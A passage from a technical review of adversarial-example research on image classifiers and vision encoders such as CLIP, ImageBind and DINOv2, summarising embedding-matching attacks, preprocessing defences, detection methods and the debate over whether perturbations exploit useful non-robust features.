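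The angle between the unaltered and perturbed means grew early in training. Su and colleagues suggest that there were at first no clear clusters for a perturbation to move an image out of, and that attacks became more effective as clusters formed. The angle later shrank towards zero.

Networks can be robust without these shared, compact clusters. TRADES, which trains on unaltered images and adds a penalty whenever the network's predicted probabilities differ between an image and its perturbed copy, also produces robust networks. However, the scatter within classes, relative to the distance between them, was roughly ten times that under adversarial training, and the class means never reached equal angles.

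Experiments by Su and colleagues suggest that collapse does not improve robustness, which Papyan and colleagues had counted among its benefits. Networks with standard training collapsed but were not robust, while training with TRADES produced robust networks that had not collapsed. *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on controlling the geometry of embeddings during training, also treats robustness as separate from the compactness of clean clusters.

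Rozenberg and colleagues had given a simple explanation of why wide gaps between clusters offer no protection on their own. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the embedding moves by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the table of slopes relating every pixel value to every number in the embedding. If $\eta$ is the smallest distance between the embeddings of two images from different classes, the perturbation needed to cross the gap is at least about

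$$\lVert\delta\rVert \ge \frac{\eta}{\lVert J\rVert}$$

Doubling the distance between a network's clusters doesn't make it more robust if its slopes also become twice as steep. Distances in embedding space are therefore a poor measure of robustness unless the slopes are known too.

Rozenberg and colleagues used this idea to train networks with wider gaps, tighter clusters and smaller slopes. On CIFAR-10, under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.02 on a 0–1 scale (about 5/255), their network was 55.2% accurate, compared with 0% for the ordinary network and 39.3% for an earlier method that focused on separating the clusters. These are upper estimates because the attack used only ten steps.

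Some researchers still hope to get robustness by arranging the clusters differently. *CCAR* (2026) argues that collapse spreads information about every class across all embedding dimensions. It proposes giving each class its own block of dimensions, separated by nearly inactive regions that can absorb perturbations. Rozenberg and colleagues' argument implies that this should help only if the slopes stay small enough to keep perturbations from crossing those regions.

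### Training images and test images

Most of the evidence for cluster leaping comes from images the network was trained on. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that neural collapse often occurs on training images but not on test images. They distinguish a strong version, in which every new image lands on the mean of its correct class, from a weak version, in which it can land on any class mean. The strong version is unrealistic because it would require nearly perfect classification even after training on only ten images. The weak version is possible in principle, but they did not observe it either.

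Su and colleagues confirmed that test images do not collapse under standard training, and found that they are even further from collapse in robustly trained networks. With adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images was below 40%, and the perturbed test images no longer formed the regular arrangement. So the shared means of unaltered and perturbed images partly reflect how thoroughly the network has fitted its training set.

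Images the network hasn't seen before form broad clusters, and a perturbed image can join one without coming close to its mean. The small angles measured on training images may therefore not hold for new ones. More collapse is also not always desirable, since in several experiments by Hui and colleagues, networks with more collapse on the training images had embeddings that were less useful for a different task.

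## The same effect in general-purpose image encoders

Apart from the untrained copies of CaffeNet, the networks that experimenters steered in the work above had all learned from labels. Training on labels teaches a network to separate a fixed set of classes, which might be why pictures are easy to move between clusters. CLIP offers a test because it learns from pictures and their captions. It is trained to give a picture and its own caption similar embeddings and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones, so its clusters come from how people describe pictures. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, learns from images alone. Small perturbations can move an image's embedding in both models.

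### Matching embeddings in CLIP and ImageBind

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, applied representation matching to ImageBind, a model that puts images, text and other kinds of data into one embedding space. Its image encoder is a large version of CLIP that turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,024 numbers. They solved nearly the same problem as Sabour and colleagues, but did not limit the size of the perturbation. The search takes small gradient steps and usually gets close to the guide's embedding before the picture has visibly changed. It took about 3,000 steps at the largest step size and 25,000 at the smallest.

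The same group (Salman, Shams and colleagues, 2024) then ran the search on all 13,394 pictures in the ImageNette dataset, in *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models*. They matched each picture to a guide from each of the nine other classes, using the real picture closest to the class mean. All 120,546 searches succeeded. In a typical run, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the altered picture and its guide reached 0.98, an angle of about 11 degrees. On a sample of 1,000 ImageNet examples, the average distortion corresponds to a typical change of only about 1.1 of the 255 brightness steps.

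ImageBind can classify pictures "zero-shot", meaning without training on the classes. It embeds the name of each class as text and chooses the name whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. It correctly classified 99.38% of the unaltered pictures and none of the matched ones. On selected classes from two other photograph collections, accuracy fell from 62.9% (MS-COCO) and 68.9% (Open Images) to 0%.

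Because each guide was close to its class mean, the matched pictures ended up near the middle of the wrong cluster, but they were much less stable under random noise than unaltered pictures. Unaltered pictures kept their correct class up to a noise standard deviation of 0.3. Matched pictures kept the guide's class at 0.02, but most of them returned to their original class at 0.03. A matched picture can therefore have an embedding typical of the guide's class even when nearby pictures in pixel space do not.

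### Sensitive and insensitive directions

Salman, Shams and Liu explain why so little change is needed by approximating the encoder $f$ as linear near a picture $x_0$, where $\Delta x$ is a small change to its pixels:

$$f(x_0+\Delta x)\approx f(x_0)+J\,\Delta x$$

$J$ is again the table of slopes, here with 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites it as

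$$J=\sum_{i=1}^{1024}s_i\,u_i v_i^{T}$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern of pixel changes, each $u_i$ is a direction in embedding space, and the singular value $s_i$ gives the strength of the link between them. The rest follows in three steps:

1. Adding a small amount $a$ of pattern $v_i$ to the picture moves the embedding by $a s_i$ in direction $u_i$. Patterns with large singular values move it far.
2. The 1,024 patterns are at right angles to one another. A pixel change at right angles to all of them does not move the embedding at all. Such changes form the null space, which has at least 150,528 − 1,024 = 149,504 dimensions.
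3. If $r$ is the remaining gap between the two embeddings, the gradient of the squared distance is proportional to $J^{T}r=\sum_i s_i(u_i\cdot r)\,v_i$. It contains nothing from the null space and gives more weight to patterns with larger singular values, so the search automatically concentrates on the changes that matter most.

Measurements on ImageBind fit this account. The directions the search found moved the embedding about 100 times as far as random directions of the same length, and about 10,000 times as far as directions in the null space. If the encoder were equally sensitive to all 1,024 patterns, each would move the embedding only about 12 times as far as a random direction, because a random direction lies mostly in the null space. The measured ratio of about 100 suggests that the encoder is much more sensitive to a few patterns than to the rest, as the singular values also indicate.

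Two pictures that no one can tell apart can therefore have distant embeddings if they differ by a sensitive pattern, and very different pictures can have nearly the same embedding. Within the linear approximation, a picture can move any distance in the null space without changing its embedding. The measurements in the null space covered only small changes, but Salman, Shams and Liu produced direct examples of large changes by matching embeddings. They altered pictures of a church, golf carts, a flower pot, a cauliflower and a strawberry until all five had almost the same embedding as a photograph of a boy with a tench, a kind of fish. They could also start from random noise.

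As with CaffeNet, the linear approximation holds only locally. ImageBind's singular values differed clearly between the original and matched pictures, so its slopes must change from one to the other.

Salman, Shams and Liu conclude that these embeddings carry fundamentally limited meaning. The null space is weak evidence for this, because a good encoder should ignore many changes to a picture. The sensitive patterns are stronger evidence. But untrained networks are sensitive too, so CLIP may not use these patterns to group real photographs.

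### Matching a picture to a text

Because CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, the target can also be text. In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) replaced the guide image with text and used the same search to move a picture's embedding towards the text's. Their targets were 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens (words or parts of words). They counted a match as successful if ImageBind then paired the picture with the intended comment, and every match succeeded. They could match one picture of a strawberry to each of the 68 one-token comments in turn.

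The changes were hard to see, but some exceeded the usual budget of 8/255. For one-token comments, the most heavily altered pixel value changed on average by 0.09 of the full range, nearly three times that budget, compared with 0.03 for three-token comments. The success measure is also fairly lenient, since a picture can be closer to one comment than to the alternatives without being very close to it.

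An image whose embedding is moved towards a text embedding may not join a cluster of images. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, cite earlier work showing a gap between image and text embeddings in CLIP's shared space. They also perturbed photographs to make CLIP, SigLIP (a similar encoder with a different training objective) and four adversarially trained versions of CLIP match them to a text description of a chosen class. They then tested whether ResNet-50, an ordinary network trained separately on ImageNet labels, could detect any sign of that class.

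Yang and Zhou measured how much the perturbation raised ResNet-50's score for the target class relative to its other scores, and subtracted the average rise for 16 random classes. At a budget of 4/255, the average rise was between 0.08 and 0.39 for all six encoders, compared with 5.71 for blending a photograph half and half with a real picture of the target class. With plain CLIP, it was only about 0.8 even at 64/255, when the changes are easy to see. Photographs that moved further towards the target in plain CLIP did not show a larger rise in ResNet-50. Stronger attacks raised the similarity in the attacked encoder without making the target more recognisable to ResNet-50.

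This result, like the weak transfer that Sabour and colleagues saw, suggests that steering plain CLIP mostly exploits details of that network. The evidence isn't conclusive, because ResNet-50 might rely on different non-robust features from CLIP, and aiming the perturbation at a text may lead the search away from patterns found in photographs.

### One perturbation, many tasks

Developers often keep a general-purpose encoder fixed and build many systems on it. A conventional attack on one of those systems may leave the others largely unaffected. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) instead attack the encoder itself, regardless of what is built on it. They use PGD to lower the cosine similarity between an image's original and perturbed embeddings, after subtracting the average embedding from both. Some encoders' embeddings all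 point in roughly the same direction, so without this subtraction the similarity would stay high even after large changes. In an example with DINOv2, such an attack disrupted both classification and segmentation (marking out the objects in a scene), while attacks aimed at either task had much less effect on the other.

*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) measured the damage on more tasks. Its attack, which needs no labels or captions, pushes the embedding away from its original position and disrupts attention, the weights that determine how much each patch of a picture draws on the others. At 8/255, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures fell to 0%. For BLIP-2, a captioning system built on an encoder of the same kind, a score for agreement with human captions fell from 1.29 to 0.07. With the smallest DINOv2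 model, the overlap between predicted and correct segments fell from 0.42 to 0.008, and the error in estimated distances within a scene rose from 0.49 to 1.46.

An attack designed for the distance task raised the error on that task to 2.60, so a general perturbation is not always the most harmful. Attacking the embedding alone ruined classification and retrieval, but attention mattered more for tasks that depend on where things are in the picture.

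All of these attacks push an image's embedding away from its starting point but not toward a specific target, so they don't show that the image moves into another cluster.

### Which encoders are easier to move

Size seems to have little effect on how vulnerable ordinary encoders are. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked three DINOv2 models with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters at a budget of 3/255. They scored retrieval, the task of ranking pictures by similarity to a query, from 0 to 100%. The score fell below 1.6% for all three models. The smallest had scored 84.5% on unaltered pictures.

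SigLIP appeared to hold up somewhat better when Belousov and colleagues attacked it inside PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 95.9% to 82.4% under PGD and to 71.0% under a stronger attack. But random guessing would give about 50%, and a language model can often guess the answer from the question alone. On open questions, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 51.8% under PGD and to 32.7% under the stronger attack. These scores don't reliably show which encoder's embeddings moved farther.

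*Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) gives a more direct comparison, passing the same 15 pairs of clean and perturbed pictures through five encoders. Patch representations moved most in DINOv2, by an average cosine distance of 0.13 to 0.18 per picture, and least in a small CLIP model, by roughly 0.05. That CLIP model divides a picture into only 49 patches, which may average out fine changes. The test used few pictures, and every encoder received the same perturbations, so a perturbation designed for CLIP could still move it just as easily.

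Adversarial training makes a much clearer difference. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a 4/255 attack reduced the average caption score from 100.3 to 9.6 for a system using plain CLIP, and from 87.6 to 55.0 for one using an adversarially trained version.

### Undoing the perturbation

Retraining a large encoder takes a lot of compute, so some defences process the picture before the encoder receives it. Belousov and colleagues compared several of these defences on the smallest DINOv2 model. One of them, dithering, reduces each colour channel to a few brightness levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. The SIA attack averages gradients over many randomly transformed copies of the picture, so that its perturbation is more likely to survive processing. The table gives classification accuracy in per cent.

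| Processing | Unaltered | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| JPEG compression | 94.6 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Blur | 90.8 | 88.6 | 69.7 |
| Strong denoising with a diffusion model | 80.6 | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| Dithering to three levels, then blur | 90.8 | 89.0 | 79.6 |

Blurring lowered DINOv2's accuracy on unaltered images by only about four percentage points but restored most of its accuracy under PGD. Its clusters therefore can't depend mainly on the fine detail that carried those perturbations. This doesn't rule out that they depend partly on other patterns people can't see, since an attacker who expects the blur might use coarser ones.

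Belousov and colleagues tested attacks that anticipated the dithering, and accuracy with dithering and blur fell only to 77.3%. But these attacks apparently did not model the blur, and some versions were weak. Even the undefended model kept 91.6% accuracy against the version that applied dithering at every step. The 77.3% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of robust accuracy.

Another defence for CLIP, which requires no retraining, perturbs the picture a second time. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) describes this "test-time counterattack", which searches for a small change that moves the embedding away from its current, possibly corrupted, position. The approach is consistent with the noise tests on ImageBind, in which small changes dislodged matched pictures much more easily than real ones.

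### What CLIP detects in pictures made to fool other networks

A perturbation made against CLIP exploits CLIP's own gradients, so one made against another network may affect CLIP quite differently. In a transfer test by Silva and colleagues, perturbations made for one version of CLIP caused another version, which has a convolutional image encoder, to fail to rank the correct caption first in only 6.6% of cases.

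Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, perturbed images to fool four classifiers other than CLIP, then examined the CLIP embeddings of the results. The embeddings had shifted in a consistent direction, and the shift grew with the maximum allowed perturbation. The paper's detector compares each image's embedding with those of ten phrases, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". It learns from 200 unaltered images how to combine the ten similarities into one score.

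The measure of success is the chance that a perturbed picture scores higher than an unaltered one; guessing would give 50%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, this was between 95.4% and 99.7% for PGD at 8/255, depending on the classifier attacked. For the Carlini–Wagner method, it was only 62.8% to 86.3%. Krakover and colleagues found that Carlini–Wagner perturbations follow the edges already in the picture and look less like noise.

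CLIP may simply be detecting noise in the easier cases. A conventional wavelet-based estimate of image noise scored 97.4% on the PGD images made against one of the classifiers, close to the CLIP detector's 99.7%. The detector's performance also depends heavily on the wording of the phrases it uses. Krakover and colleagues chose phrases that worked well on validation images, and found that the obvious "A noisy image" hardly distinguished adversarial images from clean ones.

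The results limit the claim that perturbed pictures have typical embeddings. A picture's embedding may be typical of the wrong class in the network it was made to fool, while CLIP places the picture among noisy or damaged ones, so typicality has to be measured separately for each network.

Krakover and colleagues did not test perturbations made against CLIP itself. Their detector would probably miss a perturbed image whose CLIP embedding closely matched that of a real photograph, because its score depends only on that embedding. The noise test used by Salman, Shams and colleagues can catch such images because it checks whether ImageBind's output changes when noise is added. On ImageNette, the test made no errors at noise levels of 0.04, 0.15 and 0.3. An attacker who knew about the test could try to defeat it by adding noise while searching for a perturbation and keeping only changes that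 still work with the noise.

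## Classifiers that learn from perturbations alone

A perturbation may exploit a quirk of one network or a faint pattern that real photographs also contain, and the perturbed picture's embedding cannot show which. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested for the faint pattern by training new classifiers on pictures whose labels matched the perturbation but not the visible content. On ordinary photographs, these classifiers did far better than chance, which should not have happened if the perturbations were only quirks.

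### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. For example, a feature could measure how furry the picture looks, or it could be a weighted sum of pixel values that nobody could describe in words. They work with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1.

A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it agrees with the label on average:

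$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ge\rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change in an allowed set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It predicts the class on ordinary images, but perturbations within the budget can make it point to the wrong class on average. Standard training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor robust features.

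These definitions do not refer to human vision. The paper's lead author, andrew_ilyas, explained in a Reddit discussion of the paper that the set of allowed changes defines robustness, and that people choose this set. Allowing larger changes makes some robust features non-robust, even though the images stay the same.

"Non-robust" and "imperceptible" are therefore different properties. Suppose pictures of one class are slightly brighter than those of another, by 6 of the 255 brightness steps. A person might notice the difference side by side, yet a budget of 8/255 could reverse it. A fine grain of 12 steps in a picture of grass might be invisible to every viewer and still be too strong for that budget to reverse. The two properties do overlap when changes within the budget are invisible, because people who can't tell a picture from a copy in which a feature has been reversed can't have been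 using that feature to recognise the class.

Usefulness is also only an average. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead standard networks on unaltered photographs, with no attacker involved.

### An example with two features

Suppose each picture consists of two measurements. The first, $x_1$, has mean $y$ and standard deviation 1. The second, $x_2$, has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 0.05. The second signal is ten times smaller, but its standard deviation is twenty times smaller, so it predicts the class better.

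If the two measurements vary independently with bell-shaped distributions, the best linear classifier weights each by its mean divided by its variance. This gives $1/1^2=1$ for $x_1$ and $0.1/0.05^2=40$ for $x_2$. For the class $y=+1$, the score $x_1+40x_2$ has mean 5 and standard deviation $\sqrt{5}\approx2.24$, so the classifier is right 98.7% of the time.

If an attacker shifts both measurements by 0.2 against the class, the mean score falls by $0.2+40\times0.2=8.2$, to −3.2, and accuracy falls to about 8%. A classifier that used $x_1$ alone would fall only from 84% to 79%. The usefulness of $x_1$ drops from 0.71 to 0.57, while that of $x_2$ drops from 0.89 to −0.89. If the attacker could shift each measurement by at most 0.05, $x_2$ would keep a usefulness of 0.45 and count as robust.

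The same example also shows a jump between clusters. If we multiply $x_2$ by 20 and treat $(x_1,\,20x_2)$ as an embedding, both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and the class means are $(1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$. Lowering $x_2$ by 0.2 then moves the centre of the first class to $(1,-2)$, which is 4 units from where it started and 2 units from the other class's mean. Someone who could perceive only $x_1$ would notice no change. They would also find the clusters meaningful, because the clusters match the classes almost perfectly, even though $x_2$ accounts for 80% of the squared distance between the two means.

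Ilyas and colleagues analyse the general case of two bell-shaped clouds. In a slightly simplified version of the problem, they prove that adversarial training learns the correct means but acts as if each variance $\sigma^2$ were larger:

$$\sigma_r^2=\tfrac12\sigma^2+\tfrac1\lambda+\sqrt{\tfrac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\tfrac14\sigma^4}$$

Here λ gets smaller as the budget grows. With λ = 10, the variances 1 and 0.0025 become about 1.19 and 0.117, and the two weights become nearly equal. The resulting classifier is right about 86% of the time on unaltered data and 76% after the shift. Making the classifier robust lowers its accuracy on unaltered data here because $x_2$ was informative.

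Conclusions from such tidy data do not always hold for photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a case where a classifier reaches perfect accuracy after training on data that an arbitrarily strong attacker has perturbed. This does not happen on CIFAR-10.

It is also not obvious what would correspond to $x_2$ in a real picture. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for candidates in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs by measuring the usefulness and robustness of each main direction in which the pictures vary. Fine-grained patterns were less robust but also less useful. No single direction was both useful and non-robust, but Goh could build such a feature by adding many weak ones together.

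Simple arithmetic shows why this works. If 400 independent patterns each have mean $0.005y$ and standard deviation 0.05, any one of them predicts the class only 54% of the time. Their sum has mean $2y$ and standard deviation 1, so it is right 97.7% of the time. Shifting every pattern by 0.01 against the class reverses the sign of the sum's mean, so the sum is then right only 2.3% of the time. Each pattern is so weak that a person looking for a single hidden feature would probably not find one.

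### Rebuilding every training picture

The first experiment used representation matching to rebuild all of CIFAR-10's training images:

1. Take a training image as the guide, and keep its label.
2. Start from another training image, chosen at random regardless of its class.
3. Alter this image for 1,000 gradient steps to bring its last hidden layer's activity close to the guide's.
4. Store the result with the guide's label.

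Ilyas and colleagues did this with an adversarially trained encoder and again with a standard one. Adversarial training produces an encoder whose embedding moves little unless the image changes visibly, so the search had to make large changes, and the resulting images look like the guides. With the standard encoder, faint changes were enough. Those images still look like the random starting images, so about nine in ten of their labels appear wrong.

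They then trained new classifiers in the standard way on each set and tested them on ordinary test images. They limited the length of the whole change (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes) rather than the change to each pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 picture, a length of 0.5 means a typical change of about 2.3 brightness steps per pixel value. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

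| Training images | Unaltered test images | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, standard training | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Rebuilt with the robust encoder | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Rebuilt with the standard encoder | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The third row was a surprise, because standard training normally produces almost no robustness. The fourth row shows that rebuilding pictures does not by itself make a classifier robust, and that the choice of encoder matters. It is also directly relevant to the matched photographs of Sabour and colleagues. A picture of one thing had the embedding of another, and a new network could learn the second thing from it well enough to recognise real examples, so the faint changes must have contained information about real classes. New classifiers with a different architecture gave the same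 results, so the pictures were not simply encoding the first network's weights.

With the standard encoder, the outcome depended on the starting point. When the search began from random noise, a classifier trained on the resulting set was only 45.6% accurate, perhaps because the pictures were so unlike photographs. With the robust encoder, starting from noise worked about as well as starting from images.

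### How much robustness the rebuilt pictures give

Ilyas and colleagues concluded from the third row that adversarial vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset and that removing non-robust features from the data can produce a robust classifier. They had tested the classifier with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with a Carlini–Wagner attack, and its accuracy levelled off at about 48% at a budget of 0.25. Later tests found much less robustness, mostly because they used larger budgets or stronger attacks.

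*Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, to test two small networks trained on robustified pictures. When the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4/255, the networks were right 1% of the time or less. One of the attacks made the networks look much more robust than the others did. The paper attributes this to the networks having become so overconfident that their gradients almost vanished, which leaves some attacks with no direction to follow.

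*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that this test left out data augmentation, the usual random flipping and cropping of pictures during training. With augmentation, the paper's classifier scored 12.4% under AutoAttack at 4/255 instead of 4.3%. At a length budget of 0.5, it scored about 19%, slightly below the 21.9% in the table, so the original measurement mostly stands at that budget. The more serious problem is the gap to adversarial training, which had already reached 70.9% in the original results.

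Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and found a wider gap at larger budgets. Their classifier trained on robustified images was 84.5% accurate on unaltered images, 42.2% at a budget of 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255. Adversarial training gave 87.8%, 83.2% and 61.6%.

Crawford and colleagues argue that the robustified classifier can still be attacked because non-robust features came back. Another possible explanation is that it uses only robust features but has quirks that an attacker can exploit. When they used the classifier as the encoder in another round of rebuilding, most of the new pictures resembled their starting images, as they do with a standard encoder. If the classifier had relied on robust features, the pictures should have looked like their guides.

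This is plausible because representation matching copies the values of a robust encoder's features but does not control how the next network computes its own features. A picture that clearly shows a dog also contains many fine patterns that go with dogs, and standard training can use them. The robustified set therefore reduces the use of non-robust features at small budgets but does not remove those features. The fourth row does not depend on that set, and Crawford and colleagues reproduced its result, with 81.5% accuracy on unaltered images.

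### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used PGD against a standard classifier to move each training image towards a target class. They kept the changes small, limiting each perturbation to a length of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and then gave the image the target's label. In one version, the target was random. In the other, each class had a fixed target, the next in the list, as in the targeted experiment by Su and colleagues, so every car was labelled "bird".

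They also used restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. The table gives the percentage accuracy of new classifiers on ordinary, correctly labelled test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

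The CIFAR-10 column is easier to interpret because its ten classes are equally common, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. In restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 original categories are dogs, so a classifier could score well by recognising dogs while failing on much else.

The two-feature example shows how a classifier can learn the right classes from wrong labels. If we shift every picture by 0.2 against its class and swap the labels, the pictures now labelled +1 have a mean of −0.8 for $x_1$, because the shift was too small to reverse its sign, and +0.1 for $x_2$. A linear classifier trained on this set gives $x_1$ a weight of −0.8 and $x_2$ a weight of 40, so it learns the robust feature backwards and the non-robust feature correctly. It still gets 93% of ordinary pictures right.

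The CIFAR-10 result has been replicated. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. The original classifiers scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, so they had not merely adapted to one much-used test set. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five collections of medical images, with training images that would look unchanged but mislabelled to a radiologist, and reached the conclusion in its title.

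### Why the fixed targets are stronger evidence

The lower score, 43.7%, is more convincing because the higher one came from random targets. With random targets, the visible content starts out unrelated to the labels, so even a slight change to it can create a useful connection between the two.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrate this with a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation budget that can change it by 0.1. Under random labelling, half of the pictures labelled "cat" are dogs, so the feature averages 0 across that label, and perturbation raises the average to 0.1. A new classifier could learn from this small but consistent shift, and would then recognise real cats by a visible property. With fixed targets, all the pictures labelled "cat" are dogs, and perturbation only raises the average from −1 to −0.9.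 The feature is still negative for the label "cat", so a classifier that learned it would do worse on real pictures.

Goh tested for this in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) by training a linear model on the relabelled pictures, using only ten features from a robust linear classifier, whose robustness one can check exactly. With random targets, this model reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so visible features can explain part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares the figure with 88%, but that is the result for restricted ImageNet.) The leakage could be larger, since a deep network might find robust features that a linear one cannot. With fixed targets, the same model scored 6.8%, worse than guessing, as one would expect if the visible features were misleading. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-target accuracy.

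Ilyas and colleagues got very similar numbers in a control. They rebuilt the relabelled sets using a robust classifier to guide the perturbations, which should leave few non-robust features to learn from. New classifiers trained on these sets scored 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones.

The fixed-target version can also be used to compare how much a classifier relies on each kind of feature. A classifier that relied on visible content would call real cars birds, so Ilyas and colleagues also scored the classifiers against test labels shifted by one class. The classifier trained on the ordinary fixed-target set scored 43.7% on the correct labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones, which means it had learned more from the faint perturbations than from the visible objects. The classifier trained on the set made with the robust classifier showed the reverse pattern, scoring 5.8% on the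 correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

The experiment probably overstates how much standard networks rely on these faint patterns in everyday photographs. PGD alters each picture until a classifier strongly favours the target class, which may make the patterns stronger and more consistent than they are in nature. The experiment shows that real pictures contain these patterns and that networks can learn them even when visible features indicate a different class, but it does not measure how much they contribute to an ordinary network's decisions.

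The random starting images in the rebuilding experiment allow the same kind of leakage as random targets, so its 87.7% also needs some discounting.

### A gap in the definition

Goh also found that the formal definition of a non-robust feature includes unintended cases. One such case comes from adding a third measurement, $x_3$, to the two-feature example. It has mean 0 for both classes and a standard deviation of 0.01, and it contains no information about the class. The feature $x_1+50x_3$ has a usefulness of 0.67. A shift of 0.2 in each measurement lowers the sum by $0.2+10=10.2$, so the feature's usefulness under attack is about −6.1. The definition therefore counts it as a useful non-robust feature, even though only its robust part, $x_1$, is useful.

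A network with many features of this kind would be easy to fool, but that would not mean its clusters depended on hidden patterns in photographs. The fixed-target experiment can distinguish the two cases. An attack on $x_1+50x_3$ works almost entirely through $x_3$ and leaves $x_1$ pointing to the original class. A new classifier trained on the results would fail on ordinary pictures, because it would learn to associate $x_1$ with the wrong class and $x_3$ would not help. Engstrom and colleagues make this argument in their reply, though they accept the criticism of the definition. The experiment is better evidence than the definition alone would suggest, but there is still no definition that separates the two cases.

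### Whether the new classifier only copies the old one

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) raised a different objection, that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, so that it still made many mistakes, and used it to label all 50,000 training images. Removing the correctly labelled images left 18,768 unperturbed images with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

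In a second example, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so it might label a dress "8". Another network, which had never been shown a digit, learned from these labelled pictures and then recognised 91% of real digits. Adjusting the clothing pictures to match the digits' average brightness and contrast raised this to 94.5%.

Wallace explains these results as distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. On this account, a network's mistakes contain a good deal of information about how it works, and the relabelled datasets of Ilyas and colleagues are one way to pass that information to another network. The information can also be passed on without perturbations.

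Engstrom and colleagues largely agree, but argue that distillation supports their account. The new networks can copy the features that the old network uses, but not its weights, since their architecture can be different. If the perturbations had changed only features that are useless on real photographs, the new network would have learned those features and failed the test. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that confident mistakes alone aren't enough, by building perturbations that fool a network but teach a new one nothing useful.

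The reply seems right, but Wallace's experiments still limit what one can infer from success with wrong labels. In the unperturbed version, the half-trained network might have labelled a horse on grass as a "frog" because frogs often appear against green. A new network could then learn to associate green with frogs, which is helpful and relies on a visible feature. Learning from labels that look absurd is therefore not evidence of imperceptible features. The fixed-target experiment does provide that evidence, because it makes the visible features misleading and confines the helpful information to a small perturbation.

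### Predicting which networks a perturbation will fool

Shared patterns would also explain why a perturbation made for one network can fool another. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that then did best on ordinary test images were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations. The same held when an attack counted as successful only if it produced the attacker's chosen class. Five architectures are a small sample, and some may be better at learning in general, but this correlation would not be expected if the patterns were a quirk of one ResNet-50.

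Engstrom and colleagues do not attribute every adversarial example to useful features, or all vulnerability to the dataset. Some adversarial examples come from quirks instead, and a particular architecture might fail to learn a non-robust feature that the data contains. Li and colleagues question how useful these features are beyond training on labels. The relabelling experiment supports the narrower claim that standard attacks on label-trained networks change patterns that help to classify new photographs.

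### Consequences for explaining a network

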